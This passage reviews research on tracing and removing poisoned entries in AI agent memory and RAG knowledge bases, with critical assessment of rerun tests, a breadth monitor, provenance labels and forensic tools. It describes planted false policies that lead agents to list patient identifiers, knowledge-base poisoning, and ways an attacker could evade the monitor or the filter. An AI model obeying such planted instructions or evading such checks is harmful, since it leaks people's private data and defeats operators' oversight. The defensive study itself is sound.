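Ahad and colleagues tested whether existing tools would find the cause. They applied Who&When, a tool designed to identify which agent in a team caused a failure, to 64 violations. One of its three methods attributed all 64 to the model, which is the result given in the paper's summary. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory. The third labelled every case "memory-ambiguous". The researchers count this last result as a failure because they expect a company to retrain when in doubt, but a careful operator could just as well respond by inspecting the memory.

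There is also no good evidence yet that companies are stuck in a cycle of needless retraining. The paper mentions 31 organisations stuck this way, but it cites Microsoft's report on assistant memory, where the 31 companies were the ones planting recommendations.

The paper also gives a proof that auditing the model cannot distinguish a poisoned store from a faulty model. According to the theorem, any series of session logs from a healthy model with a false policy in its store could also have come from a faulty model with a clean store. To construct the matching case, the researchers replace the false policy with harmless filler that ranks equally high in searches, and they assume a model that commits the violation equally often on its own.

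The argument works for an auditor who sees only outputs and classifier verdicts. However, the session logs in the proof also record the retrieved text, which is the false policy in one case and filler in the other. The proof treats the logs as identical because no classifier flags either text. An operator with retrieval logs can read the text, and can also run the model with an empty store. A healthy model then stops committing the violation, while a faulty one continues.

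The theorem therefore proves only that outputs alone don't reveal the cause of an error. Retrieval logs narrow down which documents could have caused it, but they can't confirm which one did, because a model can ignore what it retrieves. In this system, three agents retrieve three documents each, which leaves at most nine candidates per session.

### Rerunning the task without a suspected entry

Ahad and colleagues propose a test that works through such a list:

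1. Run the task three times with the full store. If most runs show no violation, stop, because there is nothing stable to trace.
2. Sort the entries by how often searches return them.
3. Remove the top entry and run the task three more times.
4. If most runs are now free of the violation, name that entry as the cause. Otherwise, put it back and try the next one.

The test identified the right entry in 21 of 25 scenarios. The researchers report this as 87.5% because they exclude one scenario in which the violation did not recur. The test raised no false alarms in 14 scenarios without an attack, but with so few scenarios the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%. All the attack scenarios came from just eight false policies that the researchers had written or selected themselves. The published figures come from the sixth run. In earlier runs, the test identified 76% to 84% of the causes,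 and two of those runs had a false alarm. Between runs, the team added repeat trials for unstable models and replaced a borderline policy.

Three repeats are enough if an entry causes the error every time, but many entries don't. The outdated tax document from the earlier example misleads the model 70% of the time. With the document in place, the chance that at least two of three runs show the wrong date is

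0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

The other 22% of the time, the error happens not to appear, and the test wrongly flags whichever uncorrupted entry has been removed. If two uncorrupted entries come before the tax document on the list, the chance of wrongly flagging one of them is 39%. With 15 repeats, the chance of a mistake falls from 22% to 5% per entry.

Removing entries one by one also fails if several of them support the same error. Dahal and Xiong found that a single planted passage was usually enough to produce a wrong answer, so if a store contains five, removing any one leaves the error in place. Testing every combination would take far too long in a large store. It is better to keep each suspect entry out while testing the next, then put them back one at a time to see which bring the error back.

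### Watching for entries that searches return unusually widely

A rerun can start only after someone has noticed an error. For earlier warning, Ahad and colleagues measure whether a document appears in the results for very different queries. With n types of query, the score of document m is

W(m) = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ d(qᵢ, qⱼ)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different queries for which the search returns m both times, and d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two queries. A document that only one agent retrieves scores 0.

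The monitor separated the two groups perfectly, with false policies scoring between 1.48 and 1.54 and ordinary documents all scoring 0. (The average distance between three queries can't exceed 1.5 by this measure, so the researchers probably scaled the scores differently from the formula.) But the test included only 18 false policies and 8 ordinary documents, and no ordinary document appeared for more than one type of query. A genuine data-protection handbook that all three agents consult would have scored as high as a false policy. Pathak and Sharma's gate had the same problem with natural hubs.

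The researchers argue that an attacker cannot evade the monitor without weakening the attack. They narrowed five policies in five ways each, and no version both scored below the threshold and kept its original effect. But a document can do harm without reaching all three agents. If only the report-writing agent retrieves it, the document scores 0, and a patient number can still end up in the report.

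### Provenance labels that last beyond a session

Some security systems label outside material as untrusted but lose the label when the session ends. Ahad and colleagues tested one such system, FIDES, on 110 combinations of policy and model. It blocked nearly all violations during the session when the material arrived. By the next session, it had lost the label in all 101 combinations where the policy was effective, and the violation occurred every time.

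Their alternative takes two changes to the code. On upload, the software marks a document from outside as "external" in the database itself. On retrieval, a text filter deletes phrases from external documents that tell the agent to include a certain field. This blocked the violation in 107 of the 110 combinations. A separate test with 55 demonstrations had less even results:

| Policies and model | Label still present | Violation blocked |
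|---|---|---|
| Financial, all models | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Health, Llama 3.1 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Health, OLMo 2 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Health, Mistral | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Health, gpt-oss-20b | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The labels lasted in every case, but with two of the models they almost never prevented the harm on health records. According to the researchers, the vocabulary of earlier outputs in the store led these models to list patient identifiers. They also note that an agent's summary of an external document would carry an internal label, and that an attacker could reword instructions to get past the filter.

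Labels of this kind are more useful for tracing than for blocking. They don't show whether a document is true, but they let an operator find everything that came from one upload, including ordinary mistakes.

### Tracing a wrong answer in a RAG system

A simpler system with one model and one knowledge base needs fewer reruns. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which starts from a user's report of a question and a wrong answer. It needs access to the knowledge base but no retrieval log, because it repeats the search. A language model then reads each of the five results and judges whether the text pushes towards the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true. RAGForensics removes the texts that do and searches again until it has found five that don't. Removed texts stay out of later searches,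 so several documents with the same error cannot prevent one another from being detected.

On three sets of questions and three kinds of attack, RAGForensics classified 97% to 99.6% of texts correctly. It did much worse in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by many of the same researchers, which tested it on four attacks that make a model refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, RAGForensics missed 61% to 80% of the planted texts, probably because instructions in those texts misled the judging model. Across five datasets, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after everything it flagged was removed.

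Ahad and colleagues report that RAGForensics found none of their false policies either, which they attribute to the policies passing content filters. That explanation is unconvincing because RAGForensics looks for text that supports the reported answer, not for harmful content, and a policy that asks for customer numbers does support that answer. The result may have more to do with how the researchers adapted the tool to agents.

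The newer system, RAGOrigin, needs the same report and access to the knowledge base, plus an open model that can calculate probabilities. It ranks all texts by similarity to the question and has the language model answer from the top five, then from the next five, and so on. It stops once half of these batches no longer produce the wrong answer. If only the top batch does, ten texts remain as suspects. Each suspect u then receives the score

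R(u) = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / 3

Here z₁ is the text's similarity to the question, z₂ is how well the open model predicts the question when given the text, and z₃ is how well it predicts the wrong answer. RAGOrigin first puts the three on a common scale by subtracting each one's average over all suspects and dividing by its standard deviation. A clustering program then splits the suspects into two groups, and RAGOrigin flags the group with the higher scores.

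In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine texts and caught almost all the planted ones, including those in the four attacks that defeated RAGForensics. Accuracy stayed at 98% or above in a store of 16.7 million texts, and also when the researchers added ten relevant texts per question between the error and the trace. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs. The standard tests used five planted texts per question, but an honest mistake may sit in a single document.

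### Errors the model makes unaided, and false reports

Because RAGOrigin always divides the suspect documents into two groups, it will flag at least one even if all of them are sound. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. This check identified 97% of the errors that had occurred without an attack.

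This figure doesn't show how often the check would wrongly clear a bad document. In the experiments, the planted answers were mostly arbitrary, so the model was unlikely to give them by itself. But a model that learned last year's tax deadline from the web may repeat it without any documents, and the check would then clear an outdated document that gives the same date. RAGForensics uses a safer order, removing the suspect documents first and then asking the question again with the rest. For errors that persist, its developers propose adding a correct document that the search will return for that question.

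Both systems also depend on accurate error reports. Someone could report a correct answer as wrong, and the software would then look for the good documents that support it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that a person verify the result. Until then, an operator can hide a suspect document from searches and keep a copy, so that a false report does only temporary damage.

### Finding the sentence inside a document

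Deleting a 30-page handbook over one wrong sentence would remove a lot of useful information. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) tries to locate the faulty words. Its system needs a fuller log than the others: the exact prompt, the position of each retrieved passage in it, and the answer.

The system first looks for the words of the wrong answer in the retrieved passages, blanks them out and runs the prompt again. If the error remains, it blanks out up to five passages one at a time and picks the one whose removal weakens the error most. It repeats this with up to five sentences in that passage and up to 12 phrases, then keeps halving the best phrase as long as blanking out the shorter piece still works. When an operator deletes a document and searches again, a new document can move up in the search results and change the answer. The system avoids this by replaying the logged prompt.

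Cui and Liu measured how much the marked text overlapped with the planted text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over six models, the scores for five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. These scores favour errors that the model repeats word for word, because the text they score comes mainly from looking up the wrong answer in the passage. The scores also exclude errors that match no planted answer, which made up 29% to 48% of the Gemma model's responses on MS MARCO.

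### Removing the entry

Deleting a document from the search index is the easiest remedy. After the documents RAGOrigin flagged were removed, attacks in its tests succeeded at most 1% of the time. After deleting a document, the operator should repeat the questions that produced the reported errors, because the search may now return a copy of it or another document derived from it. In three of the scenarios Ahad and colleagues used to test their rerun method, gpt-oss-20b kept listing patient identifiers after the false policy was removed. If the system saves its own outputs, the operator should check those too.

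Deleting an entry can also leave an agent without correct information it needs to finish its task, so a verified replacement is better where one exists. StateWise, a system by Peng and colleagues, makes the corrected value active only in the projects where it applies. It keeps the old value and the evidence against it, which helps if the correction later turns out to be wrong. If StateWise cannot establish what is true, it stops the agent from acting.

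To remove a memory record and everything derived from it, an operator needs to know which records the agent had retrieved each time it wrote a new one. The operator can then hide the bad record along with the later notes, summaries and skills that trace back to it. Hiding only the original record leaves much of the problem in place. SkillX, for example, kept selecting harmful skills after Ying and colleagues had deleted their sources.

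The links will also lead to many harmless records. In MemoryDojo, agents usually did not obey the untuned planted instructions they retrieved, so most sessions that retrieved a bad record probably wrote nothing harmful. Deleting every linked record would destroy a lot of good work. It makes more sense to hide them all at first, restore those that pass a check, and recreate any other useful ones from clean sources. The logs of affected runs need the same treatment, or the agent may derive the faulty rule from them again.

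**Training and reward examples.** Retraining is the right remedy if the error persists without documents, memories or the usual system prompt. The developer has to find the responsible examples, remove them and retrain from a version of the model that never saw them. An older method called Poison Forensics, which Zhang and colleagues describe, helps find them by repeatedly clustering the training examples and setting aside those that look harmless. Such methods generally need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model from a provider can't use them. It can only send the provider its evidence and meanwhile add an instruction to the prompt, switch models or return to an older version.

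Even a provider may be unable to identify which examples to remove, as when harmless-looking answers carried a teacher model's bias. The only practical guide is then a record of which model wrote which training text. A fix can also come too late. OpenAI removed the reward signal behind its models' references to goblins, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and still made them.

### Answers that have already gone out

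Removing an entry doesn't correct the answers it has already affected. In the tax example, the search returns the outdated document for 1.8% of the fleet's 100,000 daily queries. If the operator removes it after 30 days, 54,000 answers will have used it. About 38,000 of them will contain the wrong deadline, and reviewers will have missed about 30,000 of those. Retrieval logs let the operator find the 54,000 answers and search them for the old date. Without logs, the operator would have to warn every customer or wait for them to miss the deadline.
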